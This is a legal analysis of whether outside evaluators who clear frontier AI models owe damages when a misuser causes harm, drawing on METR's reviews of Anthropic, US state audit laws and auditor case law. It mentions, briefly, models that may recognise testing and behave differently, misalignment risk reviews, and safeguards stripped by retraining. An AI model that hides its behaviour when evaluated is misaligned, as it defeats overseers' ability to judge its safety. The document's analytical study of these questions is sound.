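# Liability of evaluators who clear an AI model later used to cause harm

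## What an AI evaluator's clearance says and how it could lead to a lawsuit

Before releasing a powerful AI model, a developer may ask an outside evaluator to test the model or examine the precautions around it, and to report whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluator liability is the question of whether that evaluator must pay compensation if its report was favorable and someone then used the model to do serious harm. Courts and legislatures have faced similar questions about accountants who audited failing companies and private firms that certified dangerous medical devices. The question became practical for AI in 2026, when the heads of several large American AI companies promised to bring in outside evaluators and Illinois required developers of the most capable models to undergo yearly audits.

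Any such dispute involves four parties. The developer trains the model and decides to release it. The evaluator tests the model or examines the developer's safety measures, and reports a judgement. The misuser, who works for neither of them, uses the model to cause harm. The victim suffers the harm, usually without having dealt with any of the others and quite possibly without knowing that an evaluator existed. A victim would want to sue the misuser first, but someone who launches a cyberattack may be untraceable, abroad or penniless, which makes the developer a better target. The evaluator is also a possible defendant because it is a named organization that put its opinion in writing, and because the developer may have relied on that opinion in deciding to release the model.

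Here, a "clearance" means an evaluator's report that a model or its safeguards meet the applicable standard, whatever the report's legal effect. An "accredited evaluator" is one that a public authority has licensed or designated to give clearances. California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act bill call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO).

### Who evaluates frontier models, and on what terms

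The best-documented evaluations of late 2026 involve METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that the danger from its own systems is low. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) names two further evaluators, SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

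Government does some of this work itself. According to Newsday (2026), an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of the national security risks of the most advanced systems, lasting up to a month before release. Outsiders know little about how the review works. In a coalition letter of September 9, the advocacy group ARI (2026) was still asking the White House to publish the framework behind it.

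A hostile lawyer would first ask an evaluator about money, because the company being evaluated usually chooses and pays the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), some of whose 48 authors work for evaluators, proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Anthropic's announcement makes it a condition that an evaluator hold no equity in the company it examines and not depend on it financially.

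Financial independence may not be enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can choose to withdraw whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. This is a critic's reading of rules that do not apply to AI evaluators, but a plaintiff could use an evaluator's honest disclosure to make a similar argument.

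METR's access to Anthropic changed a great deal within one autumn. METR based a review published on October 20 on a single document, Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. By then, six METR employees were already working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

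Anthropic redacted more when the evaluators had better access. It cut nothing from the October 20 review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, omitted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had happened. Anthropic's reason may be a good one, but a victim could not tell from the published text whether the evaluators had reasoned carefully, and would need a court order to get the rest.

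### How an evaluator words its judgement

An AI evaluation can reach a qualified conclusion instead of a simple pass or fail. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims the developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes said their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk had there been one.

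An evaluator can be asked whether the developer's conclusion is correct, or whether the developer's evidence is good enough to support it. Jurkovic and colleagues, as outside experts, answered the two questions differently. They agreed that the risk was low, which was more or less a clearance, but they did not clear the developer's reasoning. If such a model later caused a disaster, the victim's lawyer would quote their agreement and the evaluator's lawyer would quote their reservations, both accurately. A liability rule should therefore specify which of the two questions a clearance answers.

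METR's other reviews are also mixed. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, but left open the possibility that the risk really was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

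A review's scope matters as much as its tone. These reviews cover what a model might do on its own initiative or how far it speeds up research. They do not clear a model against misuse, so they would be of little use to a hospital attacked by hackers. Brundage and colleagues treat deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and wider social effects as separate categories of risk, each of which an auditor should address. A report that covers only one of them offers no opinion on the others. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and has an interest in stricter professional standards, but the example is believable regardless.

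### Levels of assurance, and why a clearance is not a guarantee

Two evaluators can reach the same favorable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show this difference. At the lower levels, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At higher levels, the evaluator relies less on the company's word and examines more, including the company's other systems, its internal processes and the full range of relevant risks.

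AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice of January 2026, and the proposal treats it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risk across the whole organization. The proposal sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody could yet perform an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organizational reasons. Only at AAL-4 could an evaluator rule out material deception by the developer.

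That last point matters most for liability, because every clearance an evaluator can give today implicitly holds only if the developer told the truth and left out nothing material. METR's October review, based on one internal document, belongs near the bottom of any such scale. The embedded team looks like a step toward AAL-2, though the proposal predates the team and does not grade it. A court that ignored these differences would expect as much from an evaluator who spent a few weeks reading a report as from one who spent months inside the company.

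Testing has limits even when the developer is candid. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts to get a model to help with an attack, and the model refuses every time. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, this would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the evaluator can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A misuser with a script can make thousands of attempts, so some might succeed even at a lower failure rate. The calculation also overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that the evaluator's attempts resemble those of real attackers, who may know tricks that the evaluator does not.

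Gueorguieva and colleagues write in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, and hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. Unlike bridges and boilers, AI models may also recognize that they are being tested. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the possibility that such awareness had weakened the test results, since a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

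Clearances also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. That works for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, where an expired clearance can prompt the developer to make changes. It works much less well for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, because anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it, even if the evaluator withdraws the report.

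A clearance is therefore an opinion in which the evaluator reports what it examined, how it did so, and what it concluded. A guarantor, by contrast, promises a result and must pay if that result doesn't occur, however careful everyone was. Evaluators do not ordinarily promise results, and harm later caused by a cleared model may be evidence of a bad evaluation but does not prove it by itself. An evaluator can also expose itself to a lawsuit by calling a model "safe" when its tests showed only that it did not manage to make the model fail.

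### What audits the law requires today

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor Pritzker signed in 2026, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the audit as the foundation of the Act. The Act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on the retention and publication of results. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, update it annually, and issue transparency reports before deploying new or modified frontier models.

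The coalition's summary lists no provision on whether anyone may sue the auditor. A drafter borrowing from Illinois would need to check the enacted text for that, and for whether the lead auditor must personally sign the report, which would identify an individual who vouched for the work. If the Act contains no rule on liability, the state's ordinary negligence law would normally apply. The requirement that developers obtain audits does not by itself show that auditors owe a duty to the public or that anyone has a right to sue them.

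Two other states are still setting up their systems. In California, besides SB 813, lawmakers passed AB 1405, which creates a state registry and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, so a bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition.

At the federal level the main commitment is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The document runs to two pages, one of which holds the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

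1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

The signatories accepted no new regulatory requirement, and Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. As Desai points out, they also didn't define who counts as a qualified evaluator, how independent an evaluator must be or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. The accord may still matter in court, because judges often consider what an industry has publicly accepted as good practice when they decide whether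 a defendant was careless. A plaintiff could cite it against a developer that signed and then skipped the outside evaluation. It would be much less useful against an evaluator, since the signatories set no standard for the evaluator's work.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer builds an open-weight model and submits it to an accredited evaluator, which clears it. The developer then publishes the model's parameters. Someone with no connection to the developer or the evaluator downloads the model and removes its safeguards by training it further on examples chosen to make it stop refusing requests. That person then uses the altered model to carry out a cyberattack on a group of hospitals.

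In the large version of the case, the attack seriously injures 60 people and causes $1.2 billion in property losses. The small version is identical except that 10 people are seriously injured and property losses are $300 million. The size matters because some AI statutes apply only to harm above a threshold, and because an insurer that could cover the losses in the small version may be unable to cover those in the large one.

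The case deliberately leaves open whether the evaluator itself tried to strip the safeguards before clearing the model, and what it told readers of its report about that kind of attack. Most of the arguments about fault depend on these two facts.

### What the victims would have to prove

No well-known judgment decides whether an AI evaluator must compensate the victims of a misused model. A lawyer should still search the dockets before assuming none exists, because AI audits are new and a trial court's first order on the question could easily go unnoticed.

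Much of the earlier legal discussion about evaluators addressed a different concern, that researchers might face legal trouble merely for testing a model. Speakers at the workshop that Appel describes in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) asked for "safe harbors", or legal protection for people who do such testing. Protecting a researcher who looks for flaws is a much smaller step than protecting a professional who missed one and cleared the model. Brundage and colleagues seem to recognize this difference. They support targeted safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, and only if the protection avoids a "liability gap".

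Without a special rule, a victim would most likely sue in negligence. Contract law is of little use because the evaluator's contract is with the developer, not the victim. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would take, and thereby harming someone to whom the defendant owed a duty. Lawyers usually divide the claim into duty, breach, causation and damage. The claimant must prove all four, which in a civil case normally means showing that each is more likely than not.

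The first question is whether the evaluator owed the injured person a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class of people. The law does not impose this duty towards everyone for everything. The evaluator plainly owes something to the developer that engaged it, but the patients in the invented case did not hire the evaluator, read its report or make any decision in reliance on it. Whether an evaluator owes care to strangers whom a misuser might injure is open to argument. One argument for a duty is that protecting such people is the whole reason for evaluating a model against misuse. An argument against it is that the class includes practically everybody, and no organization could take on work with so large a potential liability.

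Breach means carelessness. The court asks what a competent evaluator would have done with the knowledge and access available at the time, and it is supposed to disregard what the disaster revealed. In the invented case, the obvious question is whether a competent evaluator would have tried training the model further. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so an evaluator that tested only the original version, with its safeguards intact, would struggle to explain why. Its position would be far better if it had tried retraining and failed where the stranger later succeeded. The wording of the report can also be a breach. Even an evaluator that did respectable work misleads the reader if it claims more than the work supports, while one that did thin work and described it honestly does not.

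Breach is difficult to judge for AI evaluators because they have no settled professional standard. A court can compare an accountant's conduct with decades of auditing rules, but AI evaluators have only a handful of proposals and their own published methods. This could favor the defendant, since the claimant will struggle to show what competent practice required. It could equally leave a jury to choose between two experts.

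The claimant must prove that the evaluator's carelessness caused the harm, although several steps separate the evaluator's mistake from the injured patient. The claimant must first show that careful work would have made a difference. Suppose the evaluator had found the weakness and refused clearance. If the law forbade release without clearance, the model would probably have stayed private. If evaluation was voluntary, the developer might have published anyway or gone to a more lenient evaluator, in which case even gross carelessness made no difference. The attacker might also have had another model of similar ability available. There is also a legal question of whether the evaluator should be liable at all for harm that a third person chose to inflict. The evaluator will argue that the stranger's crime broke the chain of causation, while the patients will argue that the evaluation was meant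 to prevent exactly this sort of crime.

Damage means loss of a kind that the law compensates. Serious bodily injury clearly qualifies, and physical damage to property usually does. Other losses from an attack on hospitals are less certain to qualify, such as the income a hospital loses while its systems are down or the extra costs to the insurers and suppliers that deal with it. An evaluator might earn a modest fee, or none, for clearing a model whose misuse then causes $1.2 billion in losses. A court that finds the evaluator liable must still decide how much of that loss the evaluator should bear alongside the developer that released the model and the stranger who attacked the hospitals.

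## Deciding who may sue the evaluator

A legislature or court could let only the developer sue, because the developer hired the evaluator. It could also allow claims from people who read the clearance and relied on it, or from anyone a careless clearance could foreseeably hurt. Judges have argued over these choices for almost a century in lawsuits against company auditors, where the claimants had lost money. In a smaller group of cases, a badly inspected product, aircraft or blood supply had injured the claimants, and judges were much more willing to let them sue even though they had not hired the inspector.

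### Ultramares and the fear of unlimited claims

Fred Stern & Co. imported rubber and depended heavily on borrowed money. In February 1924 its accountants, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of about $1.07 million, when the company was insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of fictitious customer debts into the ledger. The auditors apparently never checked the entry against the journal, where nothing supported it. They gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing that it would show them to lenders and others, but not which ones.

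One copy reached Ultramares, a finance company that had never lent to Stern and insisted on seeing certified accounts. It made a series of loans, including three totaling $165,000 in December 1924, and Stern was bankrupt by January 2. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576. New York's highest court agreed that the jury could find the audit careless, but threw out the award. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Chief Judge Cardozo (1931) reasoned that a duty of care to every lender would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

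The same court had earlier held public weighers liable to a buyer of beans who overpaid because their certificate gave the wrong weight. Cardozo distinguished that case because the weighers had made the certificate for the buyer's use and sent the buyer a copy. Touche had done its audit mainly for Stern, and any benefit to lenders was incidental.

Under this rule only the client can sue for carelessness, unless someone else is as close to the job as the bean buyer was. Lawyers call the link between the parties to a contract "privity", and New York still requires something near it. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), its highest court set three conditions: the accountant knew the report's particular purpose, knew which party would rely on it, and did something linking the accountant to that party. The court allowed a suit by a lender that had met and talked regularly with the auditor,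 but not by one without such contact. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), California's Chief Justice Lucas pointed out that the New York judges had given no reason for requiring the link.

Cardozo held that creditors and investors who saw the certificate could still sue for fraud, which he defined broadly. An auditor commits fraud by giving an opinion it does not genuinely hold, or by stating as a known fact something it never checked. He ordered a new trial on fraud because Touche had certified, as a fact, that the balance sheet agreed with the books. An AI evaluator that writes "we tried to remove the safeguards by retraining" is also stating a fact. If it never ran the test, a rule that only clients can sue for negligence would not protect it from a fraud suit by others.

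### Section 552, and New Jersey's wider rule

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes "Restatements" of the common law that courts may adopt. Under Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business is liable for money they lose by justifiably relying on it. To recover, the claimant must belong to a limited group that the supplier intends to guide or knows its client intends to guide. The loss must also arise from a transaction that the supplier intends to influence or knows its client intends to influence, or from a substantially similar one.

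In the Restatement's examples, an auditor's liability depends heavily on what the client tells it. If the client says that it needs the audit to obtain a $50,000 loan, the auditor can be liable to the lender without knowing its name. If the auditor agrees to the work on the understanding that one specified bank will receive the report, other lenders who see it cannot sue. A bank that relies on a routine annual audit made for no particular purpose cannot sue either, even though every auditor knows that banks read such reports. The reasoning is that an auditor can decide whether to accept a risk, and what to charge for it, if it knows roughly how large the transaction is and how many people the report will influence.

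New Jersey went further in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (Schreiber, 1983), which held that an auditor owes care to everyone it should reasonably foresee will receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose and rely on them. Harry and Barry Rosenblum had sold their business for shares in Giant Stores, a company that Touche Ross had audited, and the shares proved worthless. The court saw no reason to treat accountants more leniently than other suppliers of goods and services. It expected wider liability to make audits more thorough, and expected clients and their customers to absorb most of the cost.

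This rule still barred suits by investors who got the accounts from somewhere other than the company. Lucas objected that such investors are just as foreseeable, and that the auditor has no control over whom the company gives its accounts to. The New Jersey court had apparently shared Cardozo's worry and drawn this line without explaining why.

By 1992 Lucas could find only two other state high courts, Wisconsin's and Mississippi's, that had adopted New Jersey's rule, and the Mississippi court had not needed it to decide its case. At least nine states limited claims to clients or people in a similar relationship, and at least 17 state and federal decisions had endorsed section 552.

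New Jersey's legislature then intervened with a statute approved in March 1995, which NJCPA's *The Privity Law* reproduces. The state's Supreme Court read the statute as restoring privity. According to Gibbons Law Alert, a legal blog, a lower court would have allowed a claim because the auditor learned partway through the job that a third party would rely on the audit, but the Supreme Court rejected it because the auditor had to know this at the time of the engagement. An AI evaluator under a similar statute would want to record, before starting work, who would receive its report.

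### Caparo and Bily narrow the class

In May 1984 the British electrical manufacturer Fidelity announced disappointing profits, and its shares, which had stood at 143 pence in March, fell to 63 pence by early June. Caparo Industries began buying them, and by October it had taken over the company. Caparo then sued the auditors, Touche Ross, alleging that the accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. Its lawyers argued that anyone could see that Fidelity was a takeover target and that a bidder would rely on the accounts.

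The House of Lords in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990) rejected the claim. Lord Bridge said that a duty of care requires foreseeable damage, a sufficiently close relationship ("proximity"), and that imposing the duty be fair, just and reasonable. When a careless statement caused financial loss, proximity required the auditor to know that the statement would reach the claimant, individually or as a member of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular transaction or type of transaction. The auditor also had to know that the claimant would very likely rely on the statement in deciding whether to go ahead. Lord Bridge doubted that proximity and fairness could work as precise tests. English courts have since said that he did not lay down a universal formula, and they reason by analogy from established cases.

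Caparo's claim as an existing shareholder also failed. Parliament required the audit so that shareholders, as a body, could hold the directors to account at the general meeting, not to help individuals decide whether to buy more shares. The purpose of the statute therefore determined the kind of loss for which the auditor was responsible. If the drafters of an AI law require a clearance without stating whom it is meant to protect, judges will have to work that out from the structure of the Act. They might conclude that the clearance exists to inform the regulator and that nobody else can sue on it.

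The Californian case arose from the collapse of Osborne Computer, which made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. Arthur Young gave a clean audit opinion on the company's 1982 accounts, which reported a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million. The investors' expert found more than 40 faults in the audit and said Osborne had actually lost more than $3 million. A senior auditor had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended telling the board about weaknesses in the company's controls, but the auditor's superiors did not tell the board. Osborne filed for bankruptcy in September 1983. After a 13-week trial, the jury cleared Arthur Young of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found it professionally negligent and awarded the investors about $4.3 million.

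The California Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to two. Under its ruling, only the client can sue an auditor for general negligence. People whom the auditor knowingly set out to guide in a specific kind of transaction can sue for negligent misrepresentation, on the terms of section 552. Anyone whose reliance the auditor could reasonably foresee can still sue for fraud.

Lucas gave three main reasons, which apply to AI evaluators to different degrees. The first was that an auditor's liability could far exceed its fault, because the client controls the information, while the auditor checks it from outside and is often the only solvent defendant left when the client fails. This reason applies well to AI evaluators, especially those that work from documents chosen by the developer.

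He also doubted that wider liability would improve audits. He quoted an economist who measured deterrence as the difference between a careless auditor's chance of being held liable and a careful auditor's. If careless firms lose 60 of every 100 such lawsuits and careful firms lose 50, extra care lowers the risk by only 10 percentage points, and a firm may do better to refuse risky clients. AI evaluators could face the same problem until they have a settled professional standard.

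The remaining argument was that lenders and investors can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit, demanding security or better terms, or contacting the auditor directly. A large company choosing an AI model has some of these options, but a patient in an intensive care ward has none. The condominium owners in *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), a later California Supreme Court case, were also badly placed to protect themselves. They said that negligent design had left their homes unsafe and uninhabitable for much of the year. The architects relied on *Bily* and argued that they had not made the final decisions about construction, but the court allowed the claim. An evaluator that only advises a developer should expect a court to reject the argument that the decision to release the model was not its own.

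### Why judges treat bodily injury differently

The auditor cases were never meant to settle liability for physical injury. Lord Bridge called the distinction between physical injury and purely financial loss one of the most important in this area of law. An American court similarly said, in an auditor case reprinted in the teaching text *Economic Harm*, that ordinary negligence principles govern a professional's duty to strangers for personal injury but not for financial loss. Even Lord Denning, whose cautious 1951 opinion on accountants Lord Bridge adopted, assumed that a careless lift inspector would be liable.

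One reason for this is that a false balance sheet can circulate indefinitely and affect any number of loans, whereas a defective lift injures only the people inside it. Injured people have also usually had no chance to negotiate, and most legal systems value a person's body above a lender's profit. An AI model weakens the first reason, because one model can help injure people in many places. That makes total liability a serious concern, but it does not make any patient's claim less deserving.

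Claims against certifiers of physical things illustrate who may sue an evaluator. In Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp. (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a man. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organization, had approved the design. A federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss the claim against the laboratory, although the man had no contract with it.

In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a Californian woman slipped on a vinyl floor in shoes she had bought and sued the publisher of Good Housekeeping, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation, because the publisher had endorsed the shoes to encourage people to buy them and she said she had relied on the seal. It did not let her sue without proving carelessness, because the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes. Her case is closest to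 that of someone who is injured after using an AI product because an evaluator cleared it.

In Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against an association that set standards for blood banks and inspected them. Snyder had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, and the association had not recommended an indirect test that could have screened out some infected donors. He had not relied on anything the association said to him. The state's legislature had restored privity for accountants a year before the ruling, but the two rules are compatible because the statute concerned financial claims against accountants and Snyder's claim was for a fatal disease.

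In the English case Perrett v. Collins (1998), an inspector certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly although its propeller did not suit its gearbox. The aircraft crashed and injured a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that both the inspector and the association that authorized him owed the passenger a duty of care. The passenger was one of the people the inspection was supposed to protect, and did not need to have read the certificate.

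These cases are good evidence that a stranger can bring a claim, but much weaker evidence that the stranger will win. The courts in Hempstead, Hanberry and Perrett decided only that the claims could proceed, and Snyder is the only case in which a jury had already found the certifier negligent. All four also concerned accidents or infection, and none involved a criminal who deliberately used the product as a weapon.

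### The Nicholas H

In the leading case on the other side, the certifier won even though the damage was physical. In February 1986 the cargo ship Nicholas H developed cracks in her hull on a voyage from South America and anchored off Puerto Rico. Her classification society, a body that inspects ships and certifies their condition, sent a surveyor, who recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The shipowners objected because that meant unloading the cargo, and on March 2 the surveyor agreed that the ship could sail with temporary repairs. The welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank within a week, without loss of life. The cargo was worth more than $6 million. Its owners recovered about $500,000 from the shipowners, whose liability was capped by law, and sued the society for the rest.

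In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords held by four votes to one that a classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of lost cargo, even assuming that its surveyor's carelessness had sunk the ship and that the damage was foreseeable. Lord Steyn, for the majority, held that a duty must be fair, just and reasonable even when the claim is for physical damage. He considered the damage indirect, unlike damage caused by a surveyor who dropped a lit cigarette into a flammable cargo. Shipowners and cargo owners had also divided their risks under internationally accepted rules, and a claim against the society would have upset that division and added another layer of insurance. He gave weight as well to the society's role as a nonprofit working for safety at sea.

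Lord Lloyd, dissenting, thought this a plain case for liability. The surveyor could not legally stop the ship, but in practice it would never have sailed against his advice. Lord Lloyd answered the point about the society's nonprofit status by saying that charitable hospitals owe their visitors the same care as betting shops and brothels do. He also found it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, and the society's own lawyer was inclined to accept that.

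The Nicholas H would help an AI evaluator most against a hospital claiming for damaged equipment, and much less against the patients. Even the hospital has a stronger claim than the cargo owners did, because the hospital has not agreed with the developer on how to divide the risk and may never have heard of the model. A nonprofit evaluator could argue, as Lord Steyn did, that it serves the public. Perrett suggests that this argument would not be enough against a seriously injured claimant, since the association that lost there was also a membership body concerned with safe flying.

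Lord Lloyd's point about practical control applies more strongly to some AI evaluators than to others. An accredited evaluator whose clearance is legally required for release has as much power as the surveyor, or more, while one that voluntarily reviews a developer's risk report may have no influence over the release. Lord Lloyd also distinguished a surveyor called to a damaged, loaded ship from one carrying out a routine periodic survey. By the same reasoning, an evaluator asked whether a particular model is ready for release is closer to potential victims than one performing the yearly audit that Illinois requires.

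### Section 324A: services that protect other people

American courts often analyze certifiers under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It applies to someone who undertakes a service for another, paid or unpaid, and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. If the provider is careless and physical harm results, the third person can recover in any of three situations:

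1. The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
2. The provider had taken on a duty that its client owed to the third person.
3. The harm happened because either the client or the third person relied on the service.

The last situation offers the injured patients their best argument. They never saw the clearance, but they can rely on the developer's reliance if it published the model's parameters because the evaluator had cleared them. Similarly, under Section 311 of the same Restatement, a person who carelessly gives false information can be liable when someone acts on it and injures others whom the speaker should have expected the action to endanger.

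The other two situations are harder to prove. An evaluator that overlooks a danger has not necessarily increased it, because the model was just as dangerous before the evaluation. The patients would have to show that the clearance increased the danger, perhaps by leading the developer to cancel its own tests. They would also find it hard to show that the evaluator took on the developer's duty, because an evaluator usually adds a second check and leaves the developer responsible for safety. This argument would be much stronger if a contract handed all misuse testing to the evaluator.

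Section 324A covers only the service the provider undertook, so the patients could not base a claim on it if the evaluator had never agreed to test for misuse.

### Who could sue after the hospital attack

The possible claimants in the invented case include the injured patients and a hospital that lost income while its systems were down. Suppose also that a software company had built a scheduling product on the original model because the evaluator had cleared it. After the attack, the company's customers cancel and it has to rebuild the product on another model. The rule on duty decides which of these claimants can sue, and those who can must also prove carelessness and causation.

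| Rule | Injured patients | Hospital's lost income | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client only, except for fraud | No | No | No |
| Known recipient and transaction | No | No | Only if the evaluator knew that such customers would use the clearance to choose a model |
| Foreseeable recipient | No, because they never received the clearance | No, for the same reason | Yes, if it got the clearance from the developer |
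| Service that protects third persons | Probably, if the evaluator undertook to test for misuse and the developer relied on the result | Only if it follows from physical damage to the hospital's property | No |

The first three rows come from the auditor cases. They do not bar the patients from suing for physical harm under the fourth row, and a court would be wrong to dismiss the patients' claim merely because they could not satisfy section 552.

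The hospital's position is the most awkward because its claim depends on the kind of loss it suffered. If the attack destroyed a scanner, the hospital has suffered property damage and can usually also claim the income it lost as a result. If the attack only locked staff out of the booking system, many courts would treat the loss as purely financial. The hospital would then have no claim under section 552 either, because it never relied on the clearance. Courts have not settled whether corrupted data counts as damaged property, so a statute should settle the question. Suppliers that lost business because the hospital closed have an even weaker claim. Lord Bridge cited a long line of English authority against claims by people who only had a contract to use someone else's damaged property.

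The software company's claim depends on what the evaluator knew about its report's readers. A clearance prepared for a developer's sales to hospitals, with a known range of contract sizes, would fit section 552 fairly well. A clearance posted online beside a free download looks more like the routine annual audit, since anyone might use the model for any purpose. Accreditation could change this, because section 552 also makes people under a public duty to supply information liable to the whole class that the duty exists to protect. A law that made clearances compulsory for the benefit of business users might therefore unintentionally create a large group of financial claimants.

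A drafter can avoid that by treating the two kinds of harm separately. People who are physically injured could sue a careless evaluator even if they had not read its report, while only the client and recipients named in the engagement could sue for purely financial loss. This follows the case law closely and excludes most of the claims that worried Cardozo. Claims from 60 seriously injured patients alone could still bankrupt a small evaluator, but limiting the amount payable is fairer than barring the patients from suing. Cardozo, Lord Bridge and Lucas all considered a much wider duty for financial loss to be a matter for the legislature, so a drafter who wants one should state it expressly.

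### What disclaimers and indemnities can change

An evaluator's contract with the developer can set the scope of the work, restrict who receives the report and limit what the developer can recover. These terms matter a good deal for financial claims. If a clause allows only the developer's board to see the report, a customer will find it hard to argue that the report was intended for them. The clause protects the evaluator much less if the evaluator then lets the developer quote the report in advertisements.

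A disclaimer can also bar claims by people who read it. In Hedley Byrne v. Heller (1964), a bank gave a favorable credit reference while disclaiming responsibility for it, and the House of Lords held that the disclaimer protected the bank. In Smith v. Bush, decided shortly before Caparo, surveyors had carelessly valued homes for mortgage lenders, and the buyers' paperwork excluded liability. The same court held the surveyors liable because a 1977 statute on unfair contract terms invalidated the exclusion. The buyers had paid for the valuations, which were bound to influence them. Courts are likely to be less sympathetic to a software company negotiating a large AI contract than to a family buying a house.

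Disclaimers give the evaluator very little protection against claims by the patients, who agreed to nothing and never saw the report. English law also prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. An accurate description of its work can help the evaluator. Unlike "we accept no liability to anyone", the sentence "we did not test whether retraining removes the safeguards" limits what the evaluator undertook to do and warns the developer against relying on it for that point.

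The evaluator cannot safely rely on the developer's license terms for protection. In Adler v. Dickson (1955), a passenger's ticket excused the shipping company from all liability, so after an accident she sued the ship's master and boatswain personally, and the English Court of Appeal let her. A developer's license likewise leaves users free to sue the evaluator unless it expressly covers evaluators and local law enforces that clause. Contracts can also let more people sue. For example, a hospital chain about to buy an AI system could ask the evaluator to address a copy of its report to the chain and accept that the chain will rely on it, probably for an extra fee.

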